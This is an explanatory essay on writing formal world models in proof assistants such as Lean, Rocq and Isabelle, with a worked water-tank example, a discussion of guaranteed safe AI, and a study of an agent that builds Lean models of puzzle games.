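# Proof assistants as a medium for formal world models: what Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can express, prove and leave open

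## What a formal world model is and what a proof assistant does with it

A world model is a mathematical description of how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Engineers write such models for aircraft controllers and epidemiologists for outbreaks, usually as a set of equations or a simulation program. A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks the proofs step by step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to settle whether a long argument is correct, and software engineers use them to prove that a compiler or a piece of cryptographic code behaves as intended on every input. Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle are among the most widely used proof assistants. A world model can be written in a proof assistant as a definition, and a safety claim about the model as a theorem whose proof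 the program can check.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Much of the interest in that combination comes from AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing is weak evidence of safety because testers may miss serious failures and an adversary may be better at finding them. They want developers of high-stakes systems to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, and they call the approaches that would produce one "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches have three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof certificate that outsiders can audit.

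A specification can mention only what the model contains, so a model with no people in it cannot support a claim about injuries. Without a world model, a verifier can relate an AI system's inputs to its outputs but not to the effects of those outputs, where most harm lies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where it cannot be exact, to allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. A model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate may not be possible, so they suggest making the model nondeterministic. It then contains a set of ways a person might behave, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one.

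The result is a model-relative guarantee, a proved conclusion that holds for the real system only as far as the world model fits it. A calculation in the paper shows how much model error can weaken this guarantee. Suppose a proof establishes that a system meets its specification for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof does not establish ε, which has to come from measurement and judgement.

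Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. They reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every other route to safe AI also relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but it supports writing assumptions down and gives no evidence that those assumptions will be good. They also argue that accurate models must be possible because an AI system able to carry out dangerous long-range plans would need one itself. That may be true, but people might not be able to read a model inside an AI system.

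People do have to read the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be open to audit because it records its designers' assumptions, and they want regulators and the public to be able to argue over the specification. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple likewise looks forward to "mathematically robust, human-auditable models". ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is building a modelling language of its own. A machine can run a neural network trained as a simulator, but an auditor would find almost nothing in it to read, while a report in English is readable but can't be run. A formal language might allow both, and if the model, specification and proof are all written in the same one, nobody has to trust a translation between them.

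*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* favours probabilistic programs for world models. These programs make random choices and can adjust to data. Theorem provers appear mainly as part of the verifier. The paper does not prescribe a proof assistant, and it leaves open whether one could also hold the world model and the safety specification.

A second motive, less tied to guarantees, is to get a world model that people can read. Some alignment researchers hope to do this by compression, using a powerful search process to look for the shortest description of a large body of data in a symbolic language people already read, such as Python. A short description should avoid repetition by defining each recurring pattern once and building later definitions on earlier ones, so a reader could trace any term back through a chain of small steps. But a program in a readable language can still be hard to follow,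 sometimes because it is so short. A proof assistant would help a little, since a reader who cannot take in the whole model could still ask for proofs of particular facts about it.

### Types, terms and proofs

Lean's language consists of terms and types. A term is an expression, and its type specifies what sort of thing it stands for. For example, `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number. A function that takes a natural number and returns another has the type `Nat → Nat`, and if someone applies it to a piece of text, Lean rejects the expression before running anything. Many programming languages do this too, but Lean's logic is dependent type theory, in which types can also depend on values. Lean can therefore have a type of lists of length 5, and a function's type can guarantee that, given a number *n*, it returns a list of length *n*.

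The same machinery handles proof. The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* introduces a type called `Prop`, whose members are propositions, and treats each proposition as the type of its own proofs. Just as `3 : Nat` means "3 is a natural number", `t : p` means "t is a proof of p". A false proposition is a type with no members. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and using the implication means applying the function. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. Lean defines "not p" as "p implies False", where False is a proposition without proofs. Checking a proof means checking that a term has the expected type, which is close to what a compiler does with an ordinary program.

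Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact And.intro h.right h.left
```

In words, for any propositions p and q, if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. To prove this, we assume that p and q both hold and call this assumption h. Pairing the second half of h with the first half, in that order, gives the required proof.

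The words `intro` and `exact` are tactics, which are commands for building a proof. When the proof begins, Lean displays a goal, the statement still to prove. The line `intro h` moves "p and q" out of the goal and into the list of assumptions, which leaves "q and p" as the goal, and `exact` supplies a term that proves it. Together they build the term `fun h => And.intro h.right h.left`, a function that takes a pair and returns it in reverse order. If `h.left` came before `h.right`, Lean would report an error, because that pair has the type `p ∧ q` and the goal is `q ∧ p`.

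Some tactics are far larger than these. They carry out long stretches of arithmetic or search for a useful lemma, and programs of that size have bugs. According to the Lean reference manual, the worst result of such a bug is a confusing error message rather than an incorrect proof. This is because a small part of the proof assistant, the trusted kernel, checks every proof. Lean translates what the user writes into a term in a much simpler core language. The kernel checks only the finished term, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model produced it. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another checker and run the same term through it.

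This is the main attraction for guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, no guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They hold that level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. That figure comes from Norman Megill, who created Metamath, a proof system whose logic is much simpler than Lean's, so it doesn't indicate how large Lean's kernel is. In Lean too, a huge checked proof by an untrusted AI system can deserve more confidence than a short proof that nobody has checked.

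The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the assumptions are true or consistent. Lean lets any user declare an axiom. The tutorial's example postulates a proof of False, and Lean then accepts a one-line proof of "1 = 0". Likewise, if a world model were written as a list of axioms and two of them contradicted each other, Lean would accept both a proof that a tank never overflows and a proof that it always does.

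### Three systems and a library

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Rocq is older and divides the work the same way. According to the *Core language* chapter of the Rocq Prover's manual, tactics build a proof term, and the kernel is a type checker for the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, a logic closely related to Lean's.

Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle, is based on simple type theory rather than dependent types, so its types cannot mention values. It has a type of lists but no type of lists of length *n* for a variable *n*, so users state the length as a separate condition and prove it wherever it matters. Propositions are terms with truth values, not types, and only the kernel can turn one into a theorem. The account of proofs as terms therefore applies only to Lean and Rocq, but all three systems have tactics and a trusted kernel. Isabelle's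 simpler logic also has advantages. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) singles out Isabelle's powerful automation, in particular Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to outside automatic provers and uses their answers to reconstruct a proof the kernel will accept.

These systems are of little use without a library of existing mathematics. To prove anything about a moving object, a user would first have to construct the real numbers, then limits, then derivatives. Lean users import all this from mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that mathlib had reached two million lines of code on October 28, 2025. In August 2026, Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, reported that it had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them produced automatically, with 770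 contributors and 28 maintainers who decide what goes in.

The maintainers keep mathlib as a single library so that all its parts work together. This suits world models because one model may need both differential equations and probability. Rothgang lists the Picard–Lindelöf theorem among the results already formalised. This theorem, which is useful for modelling physical processes, gives conditions under which a differential equation has exactly one solution from a given starting point.

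Mathlib is a library of mathematics. It has derivatives and probability measures, but anyone who wants to model a pump or a patient has to define it. Rothgang points out that people still have to review the definitions used in a formal proof. Experts review mathlib's definitions before they enter the library, and many later users would run into problems with a bad one. A new world model starts without any of that scrutiny.

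### A tank with a drain valve

The running example from here on is a tank that holds up to 10 units of water. In each step, one unit flows in. A drain valve opens when the level is 8 or more, and the open drain removes two units in that step. The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 10. The world model consists of the inflow and the effect of the drain. The rule that opens the valve has the role that an AI system would have in a more ambitious example.

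The English description still leaves open whether the valve responds to the level before or after the step's inflow. We will use the level before the inflow, so an empty tank fills one unit at a time until it reaches 8, then alternates between 7 and 8 forever. If the valve responded to the level after the inflow, the water would rise from 7 to 8 and drain to 6 within a single step. Both tanks are safe, but they behave differently, so a definition in a proof assistant has to specify which one it describes.

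The tank is a useful example because it is easy to complicate, even though nobody needs a computer to see that the water stays below 10. The inflow can become continuous or random, somebody can force the valve shut, and the sensor can misread the level. Each change requires the language to express more about the world. Writing this down is specification, which Tan counts as the first of two bottlenecks in formal verification. Tan's example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean. Just stating the key intermediate theorem took a team of experts a month, even though this was pure mathematics and the terms already had agreed meanings.

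The other bottleneck Tan identifies is finding the proofs. In published software projects, the proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code, and large projects take years of expert work. AI systems that prove hard theorems on their own have begun to reduce the human effort required.

Anyone relying on an accepted proof must still trust the kernel, which is a program and may have bugs, and the statement of the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that their proof uses only the standard axioms, and then to ask whether they have proved what they claim, a point it calls "more complex than it seems".

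## Writing states, actions and rules as types

To describe a world that moves in steps, someone has to define what a state is, which actions each state allows, what an action does, and which states count as safe. In Lean each of these takes a few lines. Here is the whole tank, including the rule that works the valve:

```lean
structure Tank where
  level  : Int
  nonneg : 0 ≤ level

inductive Action (s : Tank) : Type where
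  | hold  : Action s
  | drain : 1 ≤ s.level → Action s

def update (s : Tank) : Action s → Tank
  | .hold    => ⟨s.level + 1, by have := s.nonneg; omega⟩
  | .drain h => ⟨s.level + 1 - 2, by omega⟩

def rule (s : Tank) : Action s :=
  if h : 8 ≤ s.level then .drain (by omega) else .hold

def step (s : Tank) : Tank := update s (rule s)

def run (s : Tank) : Nat → Tank
  | 0     => s
  | n + 1 => step (run s n)

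def Safe (s : Tank) : Prop := s.level ≤ 10
```

A structure is a record with named fields. `Tank` has two fields, an integer level and a proof that the level is not negative. Constructing a `Tank` requires both, so no tank in the model can have a negative level. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes a moving particle in the same way, with fields for its mass, its velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. The paper's theorem that kinetic energy is never negative uses the proof stored in the particle, so it needs no separate condition on the mass.

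The type `Action s` depends on the state `s`, so each state has its own actions. Keeping the valve shut (`hold`) is always an option. Opening the valve (`drain`) lowers the level by one overall, so `drain` requires a proof that the tank already contains at least one unit. No such proof exists for an empty tank, so nobody can write an illegal action and the program doesn't need to check for one. The proof is also used in `update`, where Lean requires evidence that the level after draining is not negative. The tactic `omega`, which handles integer arithmetic, derives that evidence from the proof supplied with the action. The same kinds of declaration work whether an engineer writes the rules or an AI agent infers them by playing a game.

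The function `run` gives the state after *n* steps. The theorem we want is that a tank starting at 8 or lower never exceeds 8:

```lean
theorem step_le (s : Tank) (h8 : s.level ≤ 8) : (step s).level ≤ 8 := by
  unfold step rule
  split
  · show s.level + 1 - 2 ≤ 8
    omega
  · show s.level + 1 ≤ 8
    omega

theorem never_above_8 (s : Tank) (h8 : s.level ≤ 8) (n : Nat) :
    (run s n).level ≤ 8 := by
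  induction n with
  | zero => exact h8
  | succ n ih => exact step_le (run s n) ih
```

The first theorem covers a single step. The tactic `split` divides the proof at the "if" in the valve rule. If the level is at least 8, it must be exactly 8, and it falls to 7. If the level is below 8, it rises by one, to at most 8. The second theorem extends this to any number of steps by induction. "The level is at most 8" is therefore an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. Since 8 is less than 10, the safety specification follows.

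Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, teach Lean to control engineers with a proof that has the same structure. Their system multiplies a number by *a* at every step, and they show that if |*a*| ≤ 1, a number that starts between −*r* and *r* stays there. They also advise writing the theorem first with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so that colleagues can compare the statement with the intended claim before anyone spends time proving it.

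### What to leave out of the types

Validity conditions should exclude only what cannot happen and leave possible but forbidden behavior to the specification. Adding `level ≤ 10` as a third field of `Tank`, for example, would make every tank safe by construction and the safety theorem trivial. But `update` would then have no correct state to return when a full tank gains another unit with the valve shut. The author could cap the level at 10, which hides the spill, or make `hold` illegal at level 10, which would not stop a real tank from overflowing. This matters more for actions. If a model's action type contains only the actions an AI system is permitted to take, a proof that the system never takes a forbidden one is trivial and gives no evidence about what the real system will do.

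Validity conditions can also contradict each other. Then no state exists, and every theorem about all states is vacuously true. An easy way to check for this is to construct an example, such as the empty tank `⟨0, by omega⟩`. Contradictory fields are less harmful than contradictory axioms because they make only the theorems about that structure uninformative. For this reason, Krippendorf and colleagues recommend putting physical assumptions into structures or the hypotheses of theorems.

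The function `update` returns exactly one next state, but the model needs several if somebody may force the valve shut. The usual tool for this is a relation, a proposition `Next s t` that holds when state `t` can follow state `s`. The water can then go from level 8 to 7 or 9, and a safety proof has to cover both. No such proof exists if the valve can stay shut for three steps, because the level reaches 11. If the author forgets to give some state a next state, "every next state is safe" holds there only because there are none to check.

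### Equal but not interchangeable

Dependent types cause trouble when two expressions for the same value appear in types. Suppose a logger stores *n* readings of the tank from Monday in `xs` and *m* readings from Tuesday in `ys`. Their types are `Vector Int n` and `Vector Int m`, where the number is the length. Reversing the combined log should give the same result as reversing each day's log and joining them in the opposite order:

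`(xs ++ ys).reverse = ys.reverse ++ xs.reverse`

This is true, but Lean rejects it before anyone can attempt a proof. The left side has type `Vector Int (n + m)` and the right side has type `Vector Int (m + n)`, and an equation needs the same type on both sides.

Lean has two notions of equality. It checks definitional equality automatically by computing both sides, so vectors of length `2 + 3` and `3 + 2` are interchangeable because both sums compute to 5. Propositional equality is a statement that needs a proof. Lean's library contains a proof that `n + m = m + n`, but this does not make the types of vectors of length `n + m` and `m + n` interchangeable. *Functional Programming in Lean*, an online textbook, explains that Lean's addition works through its second argument, so `n + 0` computes to `n`, but `0 + n` stays as it is until `n` has a value. No algorithm can decide in general whether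 two expressions are equal, so Lean settles only the routine cases automatically.

A user can work around this by inserting a cast, which converts a term from one type to the other using a proof that the types are equal, or by using heterogeneous equality, which permits different types on the two sides. The Lean reference manual gives both solutions for a similar problem with three vectors and advises avoiding both where possible. Casts complicate later proofs, and heterogeneous equality lacks some of the rules that make ordinary equality useful.

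The tank example has the same problem. Running the tank for *m* steps and then *n* more leads to the same state as running it for *m* + *n* steps, but an action for `run s (m + n)` must be converted before it has the right type for `run (run s m) n`. Products of Markov kernels, which describe chains of random steps, raise a related problem. Types that mention functions would also make a shared library of world models harder to maintain. Replacing such a function with a faster one that gives identical answers can break other people's code, because the algorithm has become part of the interface.

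Dependent types can also slow a proof assistant down. Jason Gross, who was writing a thesis on the performance of proof assistants, attributed a large class of slowdowns in Coq to the use or misuse of dependent types, in an exchange that Gordon (2020) replied to in *Why dependent type theory?*. Experienced users often respond by keeping their types plain. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) first defined certain series using functions on the positive whole numbers. Converting between the positive numbers and all the natural numbers was so awkward that they switched to functions on all natural numbers and ignored the value at zero.

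### Division by zero

Functions in Lean are total, meaning they return a value for every input of the right type, so division must return a value even when the divisor is zero. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle commonly make 1/0 equal to 0. In Lean, the square root of a negative real number is also 0, and so is 2 − 3 for natural numbers, which have no negatives. If the tank's level were a natural number and `drain` did not require a proof that the tank held enough, the model would let two units leave a tank that held one and then record the level as 0.

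None of this makes Lean inconsistent. The familiar false proofs of 1 = 0 fail because the rule for cancelling a factor requires the factor to be nonzero. But it does change what statements mean. Suppose an engineer writes the requirement that the tank can empty within five minutes as `level / rate ≤ 5`, where `rate` is the flow through the open drain. If the drain is blocked, the rate is 0, so the quotient is 0 and the tank meets its specification. Writing `level ≤ 5 * rate` avoids the problem.

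The convention sometimes exposes a missing assumption. Mejari and colleagues consider a measurement *y* = φθ with a known φ and recover the unknown θ as *y*/φ. When φ is 0, Lean evaluates the quotient as 0 whatever θ is, so the equation *y*/φ = θ is false in general and Lean accepts no proof until the statement includes the hypothesis φ ≠ 0. Upper bounds, which are common in safety specifications, don't expose the missing assumption in this way, because 0 satisfies most of them.

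Integrals follow the same convention. If a function has no finite integral, mathlib's standard integral of it is 0, so a model in which the expected damage is infinite would satisfy "the expected damage is at most 1". Boldt (2025) objected to the convention on the Lean community's forum, in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*. Boldt's example was the rule for changing variables, which mathlib states without assuming that either integral exists. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that the theorem just before it in mathlib proves that one exists exactly when the other does. A world model would need such companion theorems for its own quantities.

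Experts can also overlook how a formal definition handles special cases. Loeffler's first announced formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis amounted to the claim that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at points with real part ½. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but earlier conventions gave Lean's version a value there, and nobody knew what it was. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that the value is about −0.98, and mathlib's statement now explicitly excludes the point 1.

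Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such problems in five collections of Lean statements used to test AI provers. Some of their checkers find divisions, subtractions and square roots, try to prove that the inputs are in range, and report the cases where the proof attempt fails. All the checkers together, including those for other defects, produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, many of which overlap. Lean confirmed a defect for 398 of the warnings, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Running similar checkers on a world model would take little effort.

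One alternative is to require a proof that the denominator is not zero, as the proof assistant Agda does according to Mulligan (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*. Jireh Loreaux suggested that Boldt try writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) that way, with a proof for every division. Another alternative is a logic with a third truth value for undefined statements. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, rejects this because it means giving up classical logic for little benefit. The convention is probably worth keeping, but anyone who audits a specification has to know about it.

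### Definitions that run and definitions that do not

The definition of the tank is also a program. The command `#eval (run ⟨0, by omega⟩ 12).level` starts with an empty tank, runs it for twelve steps and prints 8. An auditor can run the code like this to check their reading of it.

Replacing `Int` with the real numbers makes the theorem false, because a tank at 7.5 rises to 8.5. The proof fails at the line that claims `s.level + 1 ≤ 8`, and the correct bound is 9. The model also can no longer be run. A program can access a real number only through increasingly close approximations, and if the level is exactly 8, no finite number of them establishes that it isn't slightly lower, so no algorithm can carry out the valve rule. Lean still accepts the definition if the author marks it `noncomputable`, and people can still prove theorems about it. Krippendorf and colleagues have to mark even their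 formula for kinetic energy this way, because it divides real numbers.

A model over the real numbers needs a second version, with fractions or floating-point numbers, before anyone can simulate it, and ideally a proof that the two versions stay close. If the part that has to run is discrete, one project can hold both the executable code and the proofs about it. For example, SampCert is a Lean library for differential privacy, the practice of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. Its noise generators run inside an Amazon product. According to a 2026 talk by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, their correctness proofs use Fourier analysis from mathlib, none of which has to run.

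The three systems treat this division differently. Rocq's logic is constructive by default, so a proof that something exists contains a method for finding it, and "p or not p" is not available for every p, because no method decides every p. If a constructive proof that each state has a safe action is in a suitable form, Rocq can extract a program from it that picks one. Users can also add classical axioms. Mulligan notes that Rocq has several versions of the real numbers, some classical and some constructive, so a theorem about one may not apply to another. Lean's developers aimed at classical mathematics from the start. One of Lean's three standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which mathlib uses freely. A classical proof that a safe action exists may not identify the action. Isabelle/HOL is also classical.

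The classical default looks like the better choice for world models, because most of the analysis and probability they need exists in classical form. An author who wants a program can still write one and prove it correct. A project that mainly needs verified controllers and little mathematics might reasonably prefer Rocq.

### The tank without dependent types

The tank looks much the same in Rocq as in Lean. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so two tanks with the same level are equal. But Rocq has no such rule for its ordinary propositions, so proving that the two tanks are equal may take extra work or an extra axiom.

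In Isabelle/HOL the design has to change, because a type cannot mention a state:

```isabelle
datatype action = Hold | Drain

fun update :: "int ⇒ action ⇒ int" where
  "update level Hold = level + 1"
| "update level Drain = level + 1 - 2"

definition legal :: "int ⇒ action ⇒ bool" where
  "legal level a ⟷ (a = Drain ⟶ 1 ≤ level)"
```

Here draining an empty tank is allowed and gives −1. Legality is a separate condition, and each theorem that needs it must include it as a hypothesis. An author can forget to do so, but this approach avoids casts and stuck computations, and many Lean users would write the tank this way too.

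Isabelle's locales remove most of the repetition. A locale is logically just a predicate, but users work with it as a named context with parameters and assumptions, such as a capacity, an inflow and the assumption that the drain removes more than flows in. They prove a theorem once inside the locale, and it then holds for every tank that meets the assumptions.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, doubted that Isabelle's simple type theory could handle modern mathematics and asked whether Isabelle could even define schemes, the basic objects of algebraic geometry. Part of a scheme's definition gives each open region of a space its own ring (a system with addition and multiplication), which seems to require a type that depends on the region. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) defines schemes in 7,300 lines using locales. It puts the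 elements of all the rings into one type and uses a function to pick out those that belong to each region. It also avoids an equality problem that Buzzard's team had met in Lean, where two descriptions of the same ring were not provably equal. This is weaker evidence for simple type theory than it sounds, because Bordg and colleagues followed a different textbook and the problem came partly from the route Buzzard's team had taken.

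Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, expected the larger project behind this work to reach mathematics that simple type theory could not handle. In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) reports, "We never hit any wall." His group's results include the first proof in any proof assistant that every field has an algebraically closed extension, which requires constructing an infinite series of ever larger fields. He writes that critics then stopped calling dependent types necessary and started claiming that they give nicer proofs, but never showed it. Paulson worked with dependent types for years before giving them up, and several people have told him that the secret is knowing when not to use them.

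Part of the case on the other side is that dependent types match how people already think. In a talk quoted in *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* (2020), Buzzard argues that mathematicians use them without knowing it. The more serious argument concerns what users can state at all. *Foundations* (2020) points out that types are not objects in simple type theory, so its users have limited means of reasoning about all structures of some kind, whatever type their elements have. For world models this matters. Lean can define the type of all worlds of the tank's kind:

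```lean
structure World where
  State  : Type
  Act    : State → Type
  update : (s : State) → Act s → State

def tankWorld : World := ⟨Tank, Action, update⟩
```

A user can now put worlds with different types of state in one list, or assert that every world in some class has a simpler counterpart that behaves the same way but has states of another type. In Isabelle/HOL, a theorem can hold for an arbitrary type of states, but no formula can assert that a suitable type exists. The usual workaround is to encode all the states in one large type. Bordg and colleagues needed a small workaround even to define schemes, adding a parameter that serves only to introduce another type.

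Isabelle therefore seems adequate for any single world model, and its simplicity is an advantage there. Dependent types are more likely to be worth their added complexity in a library of models that people combine, compare and simplify.

### Hosting another modelling language

Engineers may already have a model in some other language, and there are two ways to bring it into a proof assistant. A shallow embedding translates the model into the proof assistant's own functions. The tank above is written this way, so its valve rule is an ordinary Lean function and all of Lean's tactics apply to it. A deep embedding represents the other language's programs as data. A tiny language for valve rules would look like this:

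```lean
inductive Rule where
  | hold
  | drain
  | ifAtLeast (k : Int) (yes no : Rule)

def Rule.opens : Rule → Int → Bool
  | .hold, _  => false
  | .drain, _ => true
  | .ifAtLeast k yes no, level =>
      if k ≤ level then yes.opens level else no.opens level
```

The tank's rule is now the term `.ifAtLeast 8 .drain .hold`, and `Rule.opens` interprets it by determining whether the valve opens at a given level. Because the rule is data, a Lean function can take it apart, list its thresholds or simplify it, and a theorem can cover every rule in the language. A shallow embedding allows none of this, because the rule would itself be a Lean function, and one Lean function cannot inspect the source text of another. However, the author must define the meaning of every construct, and a mistake in a definition affects every model in the language.

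Proofs about programs can also become slow as the programs grow. The Lean FRO talk presents a test problem by Andres Erbsen of Google, which uses a deeply embedded language with assignments, sequences and inputs. With Lean's default tools, the time to prove a program correct grew faster than linearly with the program's length. With a new framework, proof time grew linearly for programs of up to 1,000 repetitions. However, that test used a version of the problem written in Lean's own programming style, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the framework.

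Large projects often use shallow embedding with an automatic translator. Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean functions, and Microsoft uses it to verify its cryptographic library. The proofs are about the Lean functions, so anyone relying on them has to trust that the translator preserved the meaning of the Rust code. With a deep embedding, they have to trust the definition of the language instead, but they can at least read it in one place. The same choice between shallow and deep embedding arises for modelling languages based on category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how systems compose.

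## Game worlds learned by an AI agent and proved about in Lean

The person who writes the tank model already knows how the tank works, but an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as success before anyone can prove anything about it. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this for video games and produces a Lean model of each game. An earlier workshop paper, Kripner's *Symbolic World Models in Lean 4 for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also covered Lean world models for learning agents.

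The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even a statement of the goal. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, the benchmark has a hidden set of games so that nobody can memorize them. Pan and colleagues used the 25 public games, so the training data for the language model behind their agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, may have included some of them.

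### From screens to rules

The agent keeps a list of conjectures about the game while it plays, each a small Python program. A conjecture has a description in English, a scope that limits the situations it covers, and a checker that tests it against a recorded transition (the screen before an action, the action, and the screen after). The checker returns true, false or "not applicable". After each batch of actions, the software runs every checker on every recorded transition. If a checker returns false or crashes, the agent cannot act again until it revises or withdraws the conjecture. Over the 25 games, the agent wrote 742 conjectures and withdrew 143.

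This rule keeps the conjectures consistent with the record, but a conjecture can fit every recorded transition and still be wrong elsewhere. In one game, walking into a wall uses energy. The agent had walked into walls on only two levels, and its conjectures predicted this energy loss only on those two, so they were wrong about walking into walls on other levels.

The agent then reorganises its conjectures. It writes a parser that turns a screen into typed objects, restates the conjectures as rules about those objects, and looks for a simpler arrangement. It can split a complicated component into simpler ones, build a component from existing ones, merge similar rules into one rule with a parameter, or divide an overly general rule into cases. Each operation corresponds to a construction in category theory and has a small theorem that Lean checks, for example that the cases of a divided rule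 cover every situation exactly once.

Those theorems establish only that the pieces fit together, so the agent relies on tests to check the rules against the game. The new rules must give the same verdicts as the old ones on the recorded transitions and reject every corrupted transition that the old rules rejected. The software generates up to 120 corrupted transitions per game, for instance by pairing a real screen and action with the result of a different move. Without them, a merged rule that accepts every transition could pass the tests.

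The result was 283 rules and 170 object types, with a median of ten rules and six types per game. To see whether the rules held beyond the record, Pan and colleagues froze the models of three games and tested them on random play that reached new screens. In the game where actions use energy, the original conjectures accepted only 67–70% of valid transitions, while the reorganised rules accepted more than 99%, mainly because the new rule deducted energy for every bump. In the other two games, the original conjectures were already almost perfect. In one of them, the rules correctly predicted the next layout in all 4,160 cases on two altered levels. In the other, Pan and colleagues changed what a click does, and the rules rejected all 4,031 transitions. This test was easy because each click now changed at least 110 cells instead of 38.

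In the last step, the agent translates object types into Lean types and rules into Lean functions, much as in the tank model. It states anything it has not settled as an explicit hypothesis of a theorem, not as an axiom. Lean replayed a winning run of each of the 183 levels, and the computed states matched the recorded screens in everything the Lean models represent. The agent translated only 220 of the 283 rules and left others in Python, such as those for displaying the remaining budget. The Lean models come with 1,374 theorems, none of which uses an axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

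The agent also plays well, scoring 99.9 out of 100 and using 43% as many actions as the human baseline in its scored runs. In 22 of the games, though, the scored run followed earlier sessions of play. Counting those sessions, the agent took 24,604 actions, compared with 17,135 for the baseline. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 100 on every game when it could run code, so good play doesn't require a Lean model. The better reason to have one is to prove things about moves nobody has tried.

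### The button game

In one of the games, the player presses buttons that move coloured tiles and wins when every marked slot holds a tile of the right colour. On the first level, twenty tiles form a closed belt. Clicking an arrow moves them all one place around, and the player needs to bring a yellow tile to the slot. Later levels have other mechanisms, and the agent ended up with eleven conjectures about four kinds of button. It then noticed that each button applies its own permutation to the tiles. This single rule replaced the eleven conjectures, and it rejected all 55 corrupted transitions that they had rejected, plus 21 more.

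A permutation doesn't create, destroy or repaint tiles, so the number of tiles of each colour never changes. This invariant can be used to prove that a goal is unreachable. Pan and colleagues recoloured the only yellow tile on the first level. The altered level starts with no yellow tiles, so no sequence of clicks can put one in the slot. The proof covers infinitely many click sequences without searching through any of them. Proving that a level can be won is easier, because one winning sequence is enough. For the original level, the agent supplied a sequence of five clicks, and Lean ran it.

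The merged rule also made proofs shorter. Pan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to settle whether each of 34 versions of the game could be won, three times with the eleven separate conjectures and three times with the merged rule. In the versions where they had removed the goal colour, the median proof fell from about 75 lines to 28. The success rate barely changed, from 99 of 102 attempts to all 102, so the main benefit was having less to write and read.

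### Bounding the cost of a win

Some goals are reachable but cost more than the budget allows. To prove this, one can use a potential, a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies two conditions. Whenever a legal action *a* leads from state *w* to state *w′*,

V(*w*) ≤ cost(*w*, *a*) + V(*w′*),

and V is at most 0 in every state where the goal holds. The first condition means that an action can't lower the potential by more than it costs. Suppose a winning sequence starts at *w*₀, has costs *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and ends at *w*ₙ. Applying the inequality to one step after another gives V(*w*₀) ≤ *c*₁ + V(*w*₁) ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + V(*w*₂), and eventually V(*w*₀) ≤ *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ + V(*w*ₙ). The last term is at most 0, so every win costs at least V(*w*₀). If this is more than the budget, nobody can win.

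For the tank, suppose that somebody works the valve by hand, that each step costs one unit, and that the goal is to empty a tank that starts at 8. The water level itself will do as a potential. It is 0 when the tank is empty, and Lean can check the inequality for both actions:

```lean
theorem level_potential (s : Tank) (a : Action s) :
    s.level ≤ 1 + (update s a).level := by
  cases a with
  | hold =>
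    show s.level ≤ 1 + (s.level + 1)
    omega
  | drain h =>
    show s.level ≤ 1 + (s.level + 1 - 2)
    omega
```

Emptying the tank therefore costs at least 8, and the bound is exact because draining eight times in a row achieves it. A potential that is 0 everywhere would also satisfy both conditions, but it would only prove that winning costs at least 0. A potential is a certificate that can be checked one step at a time, though a good one can be hard to find.

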